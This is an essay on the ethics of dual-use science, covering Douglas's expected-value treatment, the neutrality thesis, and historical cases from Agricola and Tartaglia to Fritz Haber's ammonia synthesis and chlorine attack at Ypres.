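# The dual-use argument: when it is wrong to build what others may misuse

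## What the dual-use argument says

The dual-use argument in the ethics of science and engineering is that making something useful can be morally wrong because other people will foreseeably use it to do harm. The classic cases come from nuclear physics in the first half of the twentieth century. Much of the later debate concerns biology, where a method that helps cure a disease may also help someone spread one.

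In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas imagines a researcher in 2030 who wishes nobody any harm. Doctors by then treat some cancers and infections with designer viruses, which are expensive to make. The researcher discovers a cheap way to produce them on outdated DNA synthesisers that laboratories all over the world already own. If she publishes, patients in poor countries may get treatments they could never have afforded. But every major army and terrorist group has access to the same machines, and one person with one machine could make enough vaccine-resistant smallpox to devastate humanity. Douglas thinks it is arguably unclear whether she ought to publish.

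### Two senses of "dual use"

*Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) traces the term to export control, where it contrasts civilian with military use. A 2021 European Union regulation keeps that meaning, applying the term to goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. A newer sense contrasts benefit with harm. In a 2018 letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use*, an ethics professor at the University of Pennsylvania dates the rise of this sense to 2001, after researchers in Australia had inadvertently made a highly lethal mousepox virus. The letter describes the older sense as more strategic and the newer one as more moral.

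The distinction between military and civilian use does not match the distinction between harmful and beneficial use. An army that gives its traumatised soldiers an effective drug is putting the drug to a military use that helps them, and only a strict pacifist thinks every weapon of national defence unjustified. Civilian use can also be harmful. *When Intent Isn't Enough* (Williams-Jones, 2026) mentions the contact-tracing tools of the COVID-19 pandemic, which public health needed but which raised fears of long-term surveillance, and workplace software that managers can use to control their staff. Armies have little use for a very lethal virus, because nobody can control it after its release, but an apocalyptic cult might be willing to use it anyway.

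When "dual use" means having both civil and military uses, it can count in a project's favour. The European Innovation Council, which funds young technology companies for the European Union, opened two of its schemes in 2026 to firms whose products have both civilian and defence applications. Euresearch's *Newsletter September 2026* advised applicants that a well-founded dual-use case could bring them more customers. Its *Newsletter October 2026* reported broad agreement among the negotiators of the Union's next research programme to drop the programme's civil clause. Dropping it would allow funding calls for dual-use projects. Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, observes that people who use the term this way acknowledge several good results and no bad ones. The fact that a project is dual use in this sense is no evidence of whether it is wrong.

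The argument depends on the moral sense of "dual use", in which a thing or a piece of knowledge can serve both good and harmful ends. Misuse is then unjustified harmful use by someone other than the maker. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about which harmful uses are unjustified, and so about what counts as misuse. For example, Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, classes all weapons innovation as bad use, including what friendly states do for their own defence. Someone who accepts armed defence will count fewer uses of the same technologies as misuse.

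Nearly anything can hurt someone, so the definition also needs a minimum level of risk. Scissors can stab, and ammonium nitrate is both a common fertiliser and an ingredient of improvised bombs. Forge, a philosopher of science, therefore counts an item as dual use only if there is a high enough risk that people will design or produce weapons with it, or a great enough threat that they will build it into an improvised one. The risk and the threat both vary with time and place. He notes that the threat of car bombs in Northern Ireland had fallen within ten years and that Iceland presumably had none, so the same fertiliser may be dual use in one country and not in another. Biologists use a stricter term, "dual-use research of concern", for work whose malevolent use could be catastrophic, as Selgelid explains in the introduction to Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*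 (2013).

### The steps of the argument

Call anything that lets people do what they could not do before, or do it more easily, a capability. It may be a material, a device, a design, a method, an algorithm or a model. Its maker is whoever discovers, designs, builds or releases it. The argument then runs:

1. The capability enables people to do serious harm.
2. Misuse is foreseeable: a reasonably careful maker would expect it.
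3. By making the capability, the maker contributes to that harm.
4. The user's free choice to do harm does not clear the maker.
5. Nothing sufficiently justifies the maker's contribution.
6. So making the capability is wrong.

The claim about contribution assumes more than it seems to. It requires that making the capability added harm beyond what would have occurred without it. If the same people would have done the same harm with another tool, or with the same tool from another maker, the maker has added little or nothing to that harm.

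The claim about free choice is more disputed, since people tend to blame only the last person who acted wrongly. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke argues in Rappert and Selgelid's volume that a person must sometimes also answer for what someone else does. This is so if she could reasonably foresee it and her own act gave the other person the means or the opportunity. Uniacke's example is a bartender who takes due care but knows that a customer will eventually drive home drunk. Answering for something means having to consider it beforehand and owing a justification for it afterwards, and a good justification may exist. Uniacke adds that someone who supplies the means has a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent the harm. Courts have their own tests for cases in which another person's act comes between the first act and the harm.

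Defenders of the argument disagree about whether making a capability that others may foreseeably misuse can be justified. In the strong form of the argument, making such a capability is itself a wrong, which its good uses do not excuse. In the weak form, foreseeable misuse counts against making it, but benefits can outweigh that concern and precautions can address it. The labels don't come from any single text. Many authors hold one of these positions, often without stating it so bluntly, and some hold one form for weapons and the other for everything else. Forge has defended the strong form for weapons research.

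In the strong form, the fifth premise needs almost no defence, because the most obvious justification, the good that the capability does, is not allowed to count. Proponents must instead explain why it should not count. In the weak form, nearly all the difficulty is in defending the fifth premise, which requires comparing the amount of good with the amount of harm.

### The weak form as an inequality

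Let H be the size of the harm that misuse would do. Let p₁ be the probability of that harm if the maker goes ahead, and p₀ its probability if she does not. Let B be the size of the benefit, with probabilities q₁ and q₀ in the same two situations. Making the capability is wrong when

(p₁ − p₀) × H > (q₁ − q₀) × B

or when the maker left out a cheap precaution, meaning one that would have cost much less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The left side is the added harm and the right side the added benefit.

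Douglas invents numbers for a project that would make a flu virus transmissible through the air. There is a 50 per cent chance that the knowledge leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people. Nobody else would do the work, so p₀ and q₀ are zero. The added benefit is 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500 lives saved, and the added harm is 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000 lives lost. On balance, the project is expected to lose 2,500 lives, even though the vaccine is ten times more likely than the attack.

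Douglas then drops the assumption that nobody else would do the work. In real cases somebody might, so the maker has to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a safe alternative. Douglas illustrates the difference with more invented figures.

| Situation | Added benefit (expected lives) | Added harm (expected lives) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would do the work | 2,500 | 5,000 | Wrong |
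| A similar laboratory has a 60 per cent chance of doing the same work | 1,000 | 2,000 | Wrong |
| A secret weapons programme would create a 3 per cent risk of the attack anyway, and no vaccine | 2,500 | 2,000 | Benefit exceeds harm |
| The same, but the maker shares the method with vaccine laboratories only | 2,400 | 1,000 | Benefit exceeds harm by more |

A similar laboratory reduces the expected good and harm in the same proportion, so the verdict does not change. The reply that someone else would do it anyway can reverse the verdict only if the others would cause a larger share of the harm than of the good, as the secret programme does here. The last row applies the clause about precautions. Restricted sharing lowers the chance of a vaccine from 50 to 48 per cent and the risk of attack from 5 to 4 per cent, so it gives up 100 expected lives to save 1,000. Open publication would pass the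 comparison and still be wrong, because a much better option was available with little sacrifice. Douglas points out that scientists rarely have only two options, publishing or not publishing, because they can also publish part of a result or restrict who receives it.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. In the first row the verdict changes at a 2.5 per cent risk of attack, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish a 2 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one for an attack that has never happened. Douglas grants this and suggests treating the sums as an imperfect indicator of what to do. He is right that deciding by instinct would only hide the same guesses.

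Two other objections concern the inequality itself. Suppose a finding has an even chance of a good use worth 100 and an independent, even chance of a bad use worth −100. Releasing it and withholding it have the same expected value, zero, yet a cautious person would withhold it. The inequality also leaves out how the harm comes about. It gives a benefit that the maker intends and brings about herself the same weight as a harm that she only foresees and a stranger inflicts, though many moral theories would discount such a harm. Defenders of the strong form depart from the inequality in the opposite direction and in effect drop its right-hand side. Douglas keeps the plain comparison as a default and asks anyone who wants other weights to argue for them.

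### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable harm

The philosopher John Mackie described a "straight rule" under which people are responsible only for what they intend. Makers seldom intend their work to be misused, so if the rule is correct, the dual-use argument fails for almost every maker.

Harm is intended when the maker aims at it, as when a programmer writes a tool so that a client can empty strangers' bank accounts. It is foreseen when the maker expects it without wanting it. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, Forge imagines a nuclear scientist who works on reprocessing spent fuel to get rid of hazardous waste, knowing that the same process yields material for bombs. Harm is foreseeable when a reasonably careful person would have expected it, whether or not the maker did. Forge's example is a railway guard who signals the driver to leave without noticing an open carriage door.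 The guard is to blame for the resulting harm, while a passenger who overlooked the same door is not, because checking doors is the guard's job.

Forge rejects the straight rule because people do hold one another responsible for what they foresee. He also extends responsibility to what is foreseeable, a bolder claim because it depends on showing that scientists resemble the guard more than the passenger. He argues that they do, since science profoundly affects everybody's life and scientists know it. In reply to the objection that nobody can predict where research will lead, he concedes that Newton could not have known all the applications of gravitation. But he points out that grant proposals routinely list the useful applications their authors hope for, so people who can foresee those can try to foresee the others.

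The mousepox work shows how a project can move from one of these conditions to another. The Australian scientists added a gene to the virus, hoping to make mice infertile as a means of pest control. The altered virus unexpectedly killed both naturally resistant mice and vaccinated mice, which suggested that someone might defeat the smallpox vaccine in a similar way. Nobody intended that danger, and it is open to dispute whether a more careful team would have expected it before the experiment. But by the time the scientists published their findings and methods in 2001, they knew the result, and the danger was at least foreseeable. Because experimenting and publishing are separate acts, a maker may be answerable for publishing a result even if blameless for the experiment that produced it.

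### Scientific isolationism

All of this assumes that makers must consider how others will use their work. Some eminent scientists have denied it. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, wrote in 1979 that the use and misuse of knowledge is "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". Marie Curie, defending research with no evident use, told an audience in 1921 that scientists must do it "for the beauty of science". Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls the view behind such remarks scientific isolationism. On this view, scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally appraising the likely uses of the results.

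This claim differs from the political claim that the state should leave scientists alone. Douglas points out that a researcher may have every right to publish and still have to ask whether she should. Refuting isolationism proves only that a researcher has to consider how her work might be misused, not that any piece of research is wrong.

Douglas begins with an example from outside science. If a company's cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illicit drugs, most people would expect it to give some thought to who its customers are. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so anyone who wants to exempt it from this expectation needs a reason, and Douglas considers four.

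Douglas is willing to suppose that knowledge is valuable for its own sake, but the conclusion follows only if that value overrides every other. If it did, governments should also take money from hospitals and schools to pay for laboratories, except where those hospitals and schools help science.

Uncertainty does not excuse researchers from considering misuse, even though they often cannot know what they will find or what others will do with it. The degree of uncertainty varies, and misuse is more likely where there is a clear route from a finding to a weapon, and evidence of groups that want the weapon, than where there is neither. Other suppliers are not excused by uncertainty either. A government that lets its manufacturers arm rebels in a civil war cannot defend itself by saying that civil wars are unpredictable. If assessing the risk of misuse would take too much of a scientist's time,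 a specialist agency could do most of it.

The third defence is that one scientist's restraint changes nothing, because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Douglas calls this an empirical claim that he is not qualified to settle, but he raises some doubts. In 2012 the leading bird flu researchers agreed to pause certain experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year even though any of them could have broken it. Small delays may also compound as later work builds on earlier work. A person can also have reason not to join a group in doing wrong, even if her own share makes no difference. Many people think about their carbon emissions this way.

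He finds the argument from the division of moral labour most promising. A defence lawyer argues for her client and relies on the court system to ensure just verdicts. Similarly, scientists might pursue the truth while governments and expert bodies judge the uses. This would avoid duplicated work, leave the judging to people with the right training, and let one body assess whole classes of research at once. The argument covers only individual researchers and research groups, since somebody has to judge the uses.

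The arrangement excuses scientists only if the other side does its part. When Douglas wrote in 2014, it mostly did not. Ethics committees examined how researchers treated their human subjects but not what others might do with the results, and most funders never asked about misuse. Williams-Jones describes a similar gap in 2026, with responsibility spread over researchers, institutions, funders and governments, none of whom can see or control the whole path from laboratory to use. He also warns against treating dual use as an accusation of recklessness, because researchers who feel accused stop talking about risks.

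Isolationism's other weakness would remain even if every regulator did its job. A system in which scientists take a quick look at possible misuse when the danger is clear and severe is better than one in which they never consider it. Such cases are rare, so the quick look takes little effort, and it might stop something terrible. Isolationism therefore justifies ignoring misuse only in ordinary research, where there was hardly a dual-use problem to begin with, and not in the case of the researcher with the cheap way of making viruses.

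## Metals and gunpowder: Agricola and Tartaglia

People complained long before modern science that useful things arm murderers, and iron was one of their early targets. In his *Natural History*, a first-century Roman encyclopaedia (translated by H. Rackham, 1952), Pliny called iron both the best and the worst of the things people live with. They used it to plough, prune and quarry stone, but also to kill in war and robbery. Missiles angered him most, and he called it "the most criminal artifice of man's genius" to fit iron with feathers so that death would come faster.

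Pliny blamed people, not nature. He almost certainly meant inventors as well as archers, because the artifice he calls criminal is the invention of the feathered missile. He did not propose closing the mines, and his examples of attempts to keep iron harmless are limits on its use. In a treaty of 508 BC the Etruscan king Porsena allowed the Romans iron only for farming, and in 52 BC Pompey banned weapons from the city of Rome.

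### Agricola's defence of metals

Other critics wanted to leave metals in the ground. Agricola (1556), a German physician and scholar, reported their case at length in *De Re Metallica* before answering it, though he was hardly impartial, since he was writing a manual of mining and smelting. The critics quoted Pliny on flying iron, but in Agricola's text the quotation stops just before the sentence in which Pliny blames people. They pointed out that an arrow can enter only one body, while an iron cannonball can go through many and shatter the strongest walls. Founders by then made large guns from copper and tin, so the critics cursed those metals even more than iron. They blamed lead for musket balls, and bronze for the bull of Phalaris, a hollow statue in which, according to legend, a Sicilian tyrant roasted people alive. They concluded that mining does mankind more harm than good.

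Agricola begins with piety: whoever calls metals evil accuses God of having made them for no good reason. The rest of his reply does not depend on religion. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot live decently without metals. Farmers need ploughshares, fishermen need hooks and tailors need needles, and even potters and carpenters need iron tools. Without metals people would live in caves and eat acorns and berries.
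2. Bad people can abuse any good thing. Robbers murder travellers for their horses and their clothes, and nobody concludes that we should give up riding or dressing.
3. The fault lies with the abuser. When a tyrant makes war on a city to get a beautiful woman, we blame his lust and not her beauty.
4. Violence would go on without metals. Angry men would fight with fists, teeth, sticks and stones, and they could still poison, strangle, drown or burn one another.
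5. So we should condemn human vices, such as anger, cruelty and greed, and leave metals alone.

The neutrality thesis, as philosophers now call the general form of this view, is that tools are neither good nor bad, so only their users deserve blame. Agricola agrees about blame but does not think metals are neutral. He reports that the Stoics classed wealth as neither good nor evil, but he counts anything useful as good. He argues that metals, like wine, strength, beauty and intelligence, are good even though people misuse them.

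Agricola's point that violence would go on without metals is a claim about how much harm metals add, and it is only half convincing. He is right about torture, since he lists methods that need only hot wax, ropes or heavy stones, and a torturer who lost his iron rack would soon find a substitute. But he never answers the point about cannonballs. A crowd with sticks cannot breach a city wall or kill several men with one blow, so people without metals would still have murdered one another, but on a smaller scale.

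The usefulness of metals is a better defence, and it does not need the neutrality thesis. Agricola lists ploughs, nets, scissors and saws at length because he is weighing benefits against harms, as the weak form of the dual-use argument requires, and for metals the benefits are much greater. The miner is also only distantly connected to any murder committed with his metal. He cannot tell which ore will become part of a pruning hook and which part of a pike, and he cannot supply one without the other.

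### From bronze to the brazen bull

If only the person who abuses an object is ever at fault, the metalworker who built the bull of Phalaris could say that the tyrant's cruelty was to blame and not the bull. Most people would think this a poor excuse.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives the fullest modern defence of neutrality. In *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”*, Pitt (2014) argues that if objects contained values in any interesting sense, we should be able to find them there. One of his examples is a set of bridges over the Long Island parkways. The planner Robert Moses allegedly had them built too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches, though historians dispute the story. Pitt replies that the drawings contain a number for the bridge's height among many other numbers, and the bridge itself contains bricks and stones. He asks what colour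 the values are and how much they weigh. He grants that engineers trade safety against cost, but thinks this trivial because every human decision involves values in that way. He also suspects that people who deny neutrality want to blame machines for what they themselves have done.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), answers with a test. An object embodies a value, he argues, if it needs certain physical features to perform a morally loaded function well and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. His main example comes from Eric Katz's work on the Nazi death camps. The camp furnaces had more chambers than ordinary crematoria, to burn bodies faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart, since there would be no burials. Such a design makes sense only for mass murder. A bronze bull built for roasting people also passes Miller's test, but bronze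 itself does not, because the properties that suit it to the bull are just as useful in bells and cooking pots. Condemning the bull is therefore consistent with Agricola's view of the metal.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, rejects much of Miller's reasoning but gives a better account of why raw metal and a finished device differ. People make artefacts for a purpose, so a hammer can be bad in a sense that a rock cannot. Pitt leaves purpose out when he describes a bridge as though it were a heap of stones with a size and a weight. Historians can look for evidence of purposes in documents, though they can get them wrong, as they may have done with the Long Island bridges. For Heyndels, later uses matter as well as original intentions. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, yet killing may be part of why people went on making it. Forge's case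 against weapons research also begins with the purposes of artefacts.

Pitt could accept that the founder did wrong without giving up his claim about objects. Even if the bull is only bronze, designing it was an act, and the founder knew what he was designing it for. The last part of the neutrality thesis, that only users deserve blame, does not follow from the rest, yet people use it as an excuse. At the Nuremberg trials Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as concerned only with technical matters. He later admitted that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task".

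Miller thinks the debate also affects what engineers may build. If death camps were neutral, he argues, an engineer would have to weigh their good uses against their bad ones, and nobody should do that, just as nobody should weigh the economic benefits of slavery against its cruelty. His position is close to the strong form of the dual-use argument, limited to things with an evil purpose. But a torture device has almost no benefits to weigh against its harms, so the weak form condemns it too. The two forms give different answers only in far-fetched emergencies, such as the plague of zombies Miller imagines, or where many people think the harmful purpose is justified, as with weapons.

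### A gunner's question

Unlike a miner, who seldom knows who will use his iron, Nicolò Tartaglia knew exactly who wanted his help. He taught mathematics in Verona and later in Venice, and his *Nova scientia* (1537) was the first attempt at a mathematical science of projectiles. It opens with a letter to the Duke of Urbino, Venice's captain general, explaining how Tartaglia came to write the book. *Metallurgy, Ballistics and Epistemic Instruments* (Valleriani, 2017) prints the letter in Italian and English.

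In 1531 a friend, an elderly gunner at the castle in Verona, asked Tartaglia how to aim a cannon so that it would shoot as far as possible. Valleriani's introduction dates the question to 1532, but Tartaglia's letter gives 1531 for the question and 1532 for a later wager. Tartaglia had never fired a gun. He worked out that the barrel should point 45 degrees above the horizon. The gunner could set the angle by putting one arm of a set square into the muzzle and reading the slope from a plumb line. Gunners had used such quadrants for more than a century. The friend thought 45 degrees looked too high.

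The next year two gunners bet on the same question. They took a culverin, a long cannon, into the fields outside Verona and fired it with the same powder and ball, one at 45 degrees and the other at 30. The shot at 45 degrees went 1,972 perches, at six Veronese feet to the perch, and the shot at 30 degrees went 1,872.

Tartaglia's gunner won by a suspiciously small margin. Without air resistance, range is proportional to the sine of twice the angle of elevation, so the lower shot should have fallen about 13 per cent short, but it fell only 5 per cent short. Tartaglia did not have this formula, but he too noticed that the distances did not fit his theory. He suspected a wrong measurement, a false report or a better-loaded second shot. Air resistance, which he had left out, could explain some of the difference, because it favours lower angles. The trial was also weak evidence, with only one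 shot at each angle.

### Why gunners began to need mathematics

A hundred years earlier, hardly any gunner would have needed Tartaglia's work. Valleriani explains that the heaviest siege guns of the fifteenth century threw stone balls of up to several hundred kilograms high into the air, and the balls did their damage by falling. The aim was to wreck as much as possible inside the fortress, so precision mattered little and an experienced gunner could manage without theory.

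Cast iron changed this towards the end of the century, when better water-powered ventilation made furnaces hot enough to produce cast-iron shot. Small iron balls could penetrate walls that small stone ones would crumble against, so armies could use lighter guns, which were cheaper and easier to move and fired at much higher speeds. Architects responded in the first half of the sixteenth century with the bastion, a projecting strongpoint from which defenders could cover the walls. To take a fortress, besiegers now tried to destroy one of its bastions, which meant concentrating whole batteries on a few points. They needed geometry to work out the distance and height of those points.

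Furnace builders, founders, instrument makers and architects all contributed to the new artillery before a mathematician did, so it is hard to say how much harm any one of them added. Many of them could truthfully have said that they were making a better furnace or a safer wall, but Tartaglia could not have made a similar claim about his work on the longest range of a cannon.

### The burned papers

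After solving the gunner's problem, Tartaglia took up larger ones: how a gun's range changes with its elevation, how to hit one target along two different paths, how to measure distances by sight and how to mix incendiaries. He wanted to make gunnery as exact as possible. Then one day, he writes, it struck him as shameful and cruel to perfect an art that destroys human beings, and especially Christians, who were always at war. He thought it deserved heavy punishment from God. He tore up and burned his calculations, and he refused to tell anyone what he could not forget, for friendship or money.

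By December 1537 he had changed his mind. The Ottoman Empire was expanding under Suleiman the Magnificent. Tartaglia wrote that the wolf wanted to get into the flock and all the shepherds had agreed to defend it, so it no longer seemed right to keep his results hidden. He would share them with every Christian, some in writing and some by word of mouth, so that each could attack and defend better. He regretted having stopped, because he was sure he would have found more valuable things by then.

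Tartaglia printed the same mathematics he had earlier burned because he now expected different users. He considered it misuse for Christians to bombard other Christians with its help, but thought they were justified in using it to hold off Suleiman. Under the weak form of the argument, the benefit had grown, and some of the killing no longer counted as the relevant kind of harm. There is nothing wrong with changing one's mind for a reason like this, and it would have been strange to ignore the threat of invasion.

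But a printer cannot sell a book only to people who will use it against the Ottomans. An Ottoman gunner who found a translator could learn as much from it as a Venetian. The Christian rulers were also less united than Tartaglia suggested, since Francis I of France was Suleiman's ally. The book outlasted the emergency, with reprints in 1550, 1551, 1558, 1562, 1583 and 1606, and buyers could use it in any war. To justify printing it, Tartaglia needed some reason to think it would help the defenders more than all its other readers, but he gave none.

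Tartaglia's account may be true, but it also deserves some suspicion. It comes from a letter in which he was recommending himself to a general, and a story of dangerous knowledge destroyed out of conscience and recovered for the sake of Christendom would have helped his case.

### What Tartaglia and others kept back

Tartaglia promised five books and printed three, two on the motion of projectiles and one on measuring distances. The fourth was to show how every gun's range varies with its elevation, how to calculate all its ranges from a single shot, and how to hit a target behind a screen or in the dark. The fifth was to deal with incendiary mixtures. He told the duke that these two were not yet in print, "because of several reasons", and that he could pass them on in handwriting or by word of mouth. Valleriani says that Tartaglia never wrote them, though he discussed some of their subjects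 in a book of 1546.

If conscience was one of his reasons, Tartaglia had arrived at the restricted sharing that Douglas recommends, since he held back the material gunners could have used most directly. But he lived by teaching and giving advice, and he kept harmless secrets too. He had found how to solve cubic equations, and he told the mathematician Girolamo Cardano only after Cardano had sworn not to reveal it. The oath did not stop Cardano from publishing the solution in 1545. Burning the papers cannot have done much to keep the 45-degree rule secret either, because the gunners of Verona had already seen it win a bet.

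Similar stories are told about other inventors, some with better evidence than others. Leonardo da Vinci wrote in the notebook now called the Codex Leicester that he would not reveal his method of staying under water, because evil men would use it to sink ships with their crews. The evidence is weaker for John Napier, the Scottish inventor of logarithms. Thomas Urquhart, an extravagant writer, claimed in 1652, thirty-five years after Napier's death, that Napier had refused on his deathbed to explain a machine for killing every large animal in a field. Napier did sign a list of secret weapons in 1596, but he was offering them for the defence of Britain. In 1676 the chemist Robert Boyle reported a kind of mercury that grew hot when he mixed it with gold, and he withheld the recipe partly because he feared the political consequences if it fell into the wrong hands. Each of these men could keep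 his secret by himself, unlike the physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission out of the journals in 1939 and 1940.

### Whether the theory helped gunners

Tartaglia worried about making gunners deadlier, but his work probably did not have that effect. His physics was mostly wrong. He treated the path of a cannonball as a straight line, then an arc of a circle, then a straight drop, although he knew the real path curves all the way. He thought the ball moves slowest, and does least damage, at the point where the drop begins. Even his proof of the 45-degree rule assumed that whatever passes from the smallest to the greatest must pass through the equal on the way, a principle he admitted geometers would not accept.

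Gunners would have struggled with the book in any case. Valleriani notes that they were eager for a firmer theory but lacked the Euclidean geometry to follow the proofs, which Tartaglia's clumsy, repetitive writing made harder. The historian Virginia Iommi Echeverría, whom Valleriani cites, argues that the book had no significant influence in Tartaglia's lifetime because it was badly written, but Valleriani thinks it interested military officers as well as mathematicians.

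A gunner could use the 45-degree rule at once, but it helped only if he wanted to shoot as far as possible, and in the wager it added 5 per cent to the range. Reliable firing tables would have been more useful, because a gunner who changed targets would not have had to waste several shots finding the range. Tartaglia's tables never appeared. Other authors published tables within a few decades, so he was replaceable, but their figures disagreed widely throughout the century, and the English mathematician Thomas Harriot had to invent procedures for extracting believable numbers from them.

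So Tartaglia's choice to burn or print his work probably made little difference to the harm done. But he could not easily have known that. He believed he was close to perfecting gunnery, and anyone who believes that has good reason to hesitate, even if the work would in fact do little harm.

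## Ammonia and poison gas: Fritz Haber

The German chemist Fritz Haber (1868–1934) affected war far more than Tartaglia did. In 1909 he demonstrated a way of making ammonia from the nitrogen in air. His process now supplies the fertiliser that feeds about half of humanity, but it also supplied German explosives factories in the First World War. In April 1915 Haber organised the first large chlorine attack, near the Belgian town of Ypres. Most people judge his work on ammonia very differently from his work on chlorine. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about acts with both good and bad results.

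### Ammonia from air

Plants need nitrogen in a reactive form such as ammonia or nitrate, and cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78 per cent of the air. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) reports that until 1914 two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertiliser came from Chilean saltpetre, a mineral. The British chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the deposits would run out and leave the world short of wheat. Some people thought he exaggerated, since estimates of how long the reserves would last ranged from twenty years to more than a century.

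Haber combined nitrogen directly with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Nitrogen and hydrogen react far too slowly when cool, but at high temperatures the ammonia they form breaks down again. Haber's early experiments, at 1,000°C and normal pressure, yielded about 0.005 per cent ammonia. High pressure increases the yield, because four volumes of the gases combine to form two of ammonia. Haber calculated that 600°C and 200 atmospheres could yield about 8 per cent. His assistant Robert Le Rossignol built a steel apparatus that withstood the pressure, removed the ammonia and recirculated the unused gases. An osmium catalyst sped up the reaction. In July 1909 the apparatus produced liquid ammonia in front of visitors from the chemical company BASF. Carl Bosch, a BASF chemist, scaled up the process for a factory at Oppau, which opened in September 1913 and made twenty tons of ammonia a day for fertiliser.

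*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) estimates that the Haber-Bosch process fed 48 per cent of the world's people in 2008. Our World in Data cites a newer estimate, by Rosa and Gabrielli, of about 3.8 billion people in 2019. The chemist Gerhard Ertl (2017) says that about a third of the world would starve without it. Many of the people it feeds would never have been born if nobody had found the process, so these figures do not show that Haber saved billions of people from starvation.

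### From fertiliser to explosives

TNT and similar explosives require nitric acid, which chemists could make from saltpetre or, with a further step, from ammonia. The military importance of this was public knowledge. In 1903 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wrote in a newspaper that "without saltpetre the best military is almost helpless", and that an enemy who blocked Chile's few harbours could leave a great power almost unable to fight.

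Germany's planners nevertheless ignored Haber's process, as Sutton notes in the magazine Chemistry World. In 1913 the process supplied less than 2 per cent of the nitrogen Germany consumed, and when war broke out BASF had no plant for turning ammonia into nitrates. The British navy cut off Chilean saltpetre in December 1914. By then Haber was working for the government, and in January 1915 he agreed with BASF on a huge expansion of ammonia production, with a state subsidy of six million marks.

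According to Friedrich and James (2017), in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, historians commonly hold that the German army would have run out of munitions in 1915 without Haber's process. Bastias Saavedra (2014), in *Nitrate*, reports a similar view from the historian Gerd Hardach, but about synthetic nitrogen in general. Hardach's version is safer, because BASF began making concentrated nitric acid only in May 1915, and Travis shows that for some time afterwards the munitions industry relied heavily on calcium cyanamide, a nitrogen compound made by a different process. Haber's process became more important from 1916. It probably helped to prolong the war, but nobody can say by how many months. Since at least ten million soldiers died in the war, even a few months would have meant a great many deaths.

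Ammonia used to make shells was not available for fertiliser. *200 Years of Pioneering Spirit*, published by Haber's former university, KIT, attributes severe fertiliser shortages, crop failures and about 800,000 German deaths from malnutrition to this diversion. The blockade, which also kept out food, was partly responsible for these deaths.

### Chlorine at Ypres

Haber's second project, poison gas, was intended as a weapon from the start. By late 1914 the armies in the west were stuck in trenches. The German high command had tried a sneezing powder and a tear gas with little effect, and its chief, Erich von Falkenhayn, now wanted substances that would "incapacitate permanently". Haber proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. He joined the staff of the gas troops and had scientists appointed as officers.

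On 22 April 1915, after calling off seven attempts because of the wind, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometres of front. The gas reportedly killed about 1,000 French and British soldiers and injured 5,000. The Germans captured ground and 60 guns but could not exploit the gap in the Allied line, because the high command had doubted the weapon and kept too few reserves ready.

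Haber then turned his research institute in Berlin into a centre for gas warfare with some 1,500 staff, and he never renounced gas. He thought modern weapons worked mainly by breaking the enemy's nerve. He considered gas humane because it could do this faster than artillery and so shorten the war. Others agreed, among them the American director of munitions, Benedict Crowell, who pointed out that in armies with masks and other protection, only 3 or 4 per cent of gas casualties died. But the soldiers at Ypres had no protection, and about one in six of the casualties died.

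### The four conditions

The doctrine of double effect goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. He believed that no private person may intentionally kill, yet he wanted to allow killing in self-defence. His solution was that the defender intends to save her own life and only foresees the attacker's death. In its usual modern form, which Rappert and Selgelid's contributor Suzanne Uniacke sets out, a person may cause a bad effect that it would be wrong to intend if four conditions hold:

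1. The act is good in itself, or at least not wrong.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify accepting the bad one.

She must also avoid the harm if she can get the good result without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. One bombs a military target, foreseeing that the civilians will die, while the other kills them to break the enemy's morale. Defenders of the doctrine think only the first may be permissible.

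Making ammonia is not wrong in itself. Whether gassing soldiers is wrong in itself depends on what one thinks of killing in war. A pacifist would condemn it along with every other attack. Someone who thinks soldiers may deliberately kill enemy soldiers can object only to the method or to the German cause. The Hague conventions of 1899 and 1907 had restricted poison in war, and Haber later defended the attack on a technicality, arguing that the treaties banned shells filled solely with poison and that the chlorine had come out of cylinders. This distinction might matter to a court, but it does not make choking people more acceptable.

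Haber probably did not intend ammonia for killing in 1909. Erisman asserts that explosives were a second motive, which Haber left out of his Nobel lecture, but offers no evidence from before the war. The factory's first product was fertiliser, which fits the motive Haber gave, the growing demand for food. If Erisman is right, however, the doctrine has the odd consequence that the same experiment, with the same results, would have been permissible for a chemist who wanted only to grow more food but wrong for one who also hoped to arm Germany. Critics such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon conclude that intentions bear on how well someone deliberated, not on whether the act was permissible.

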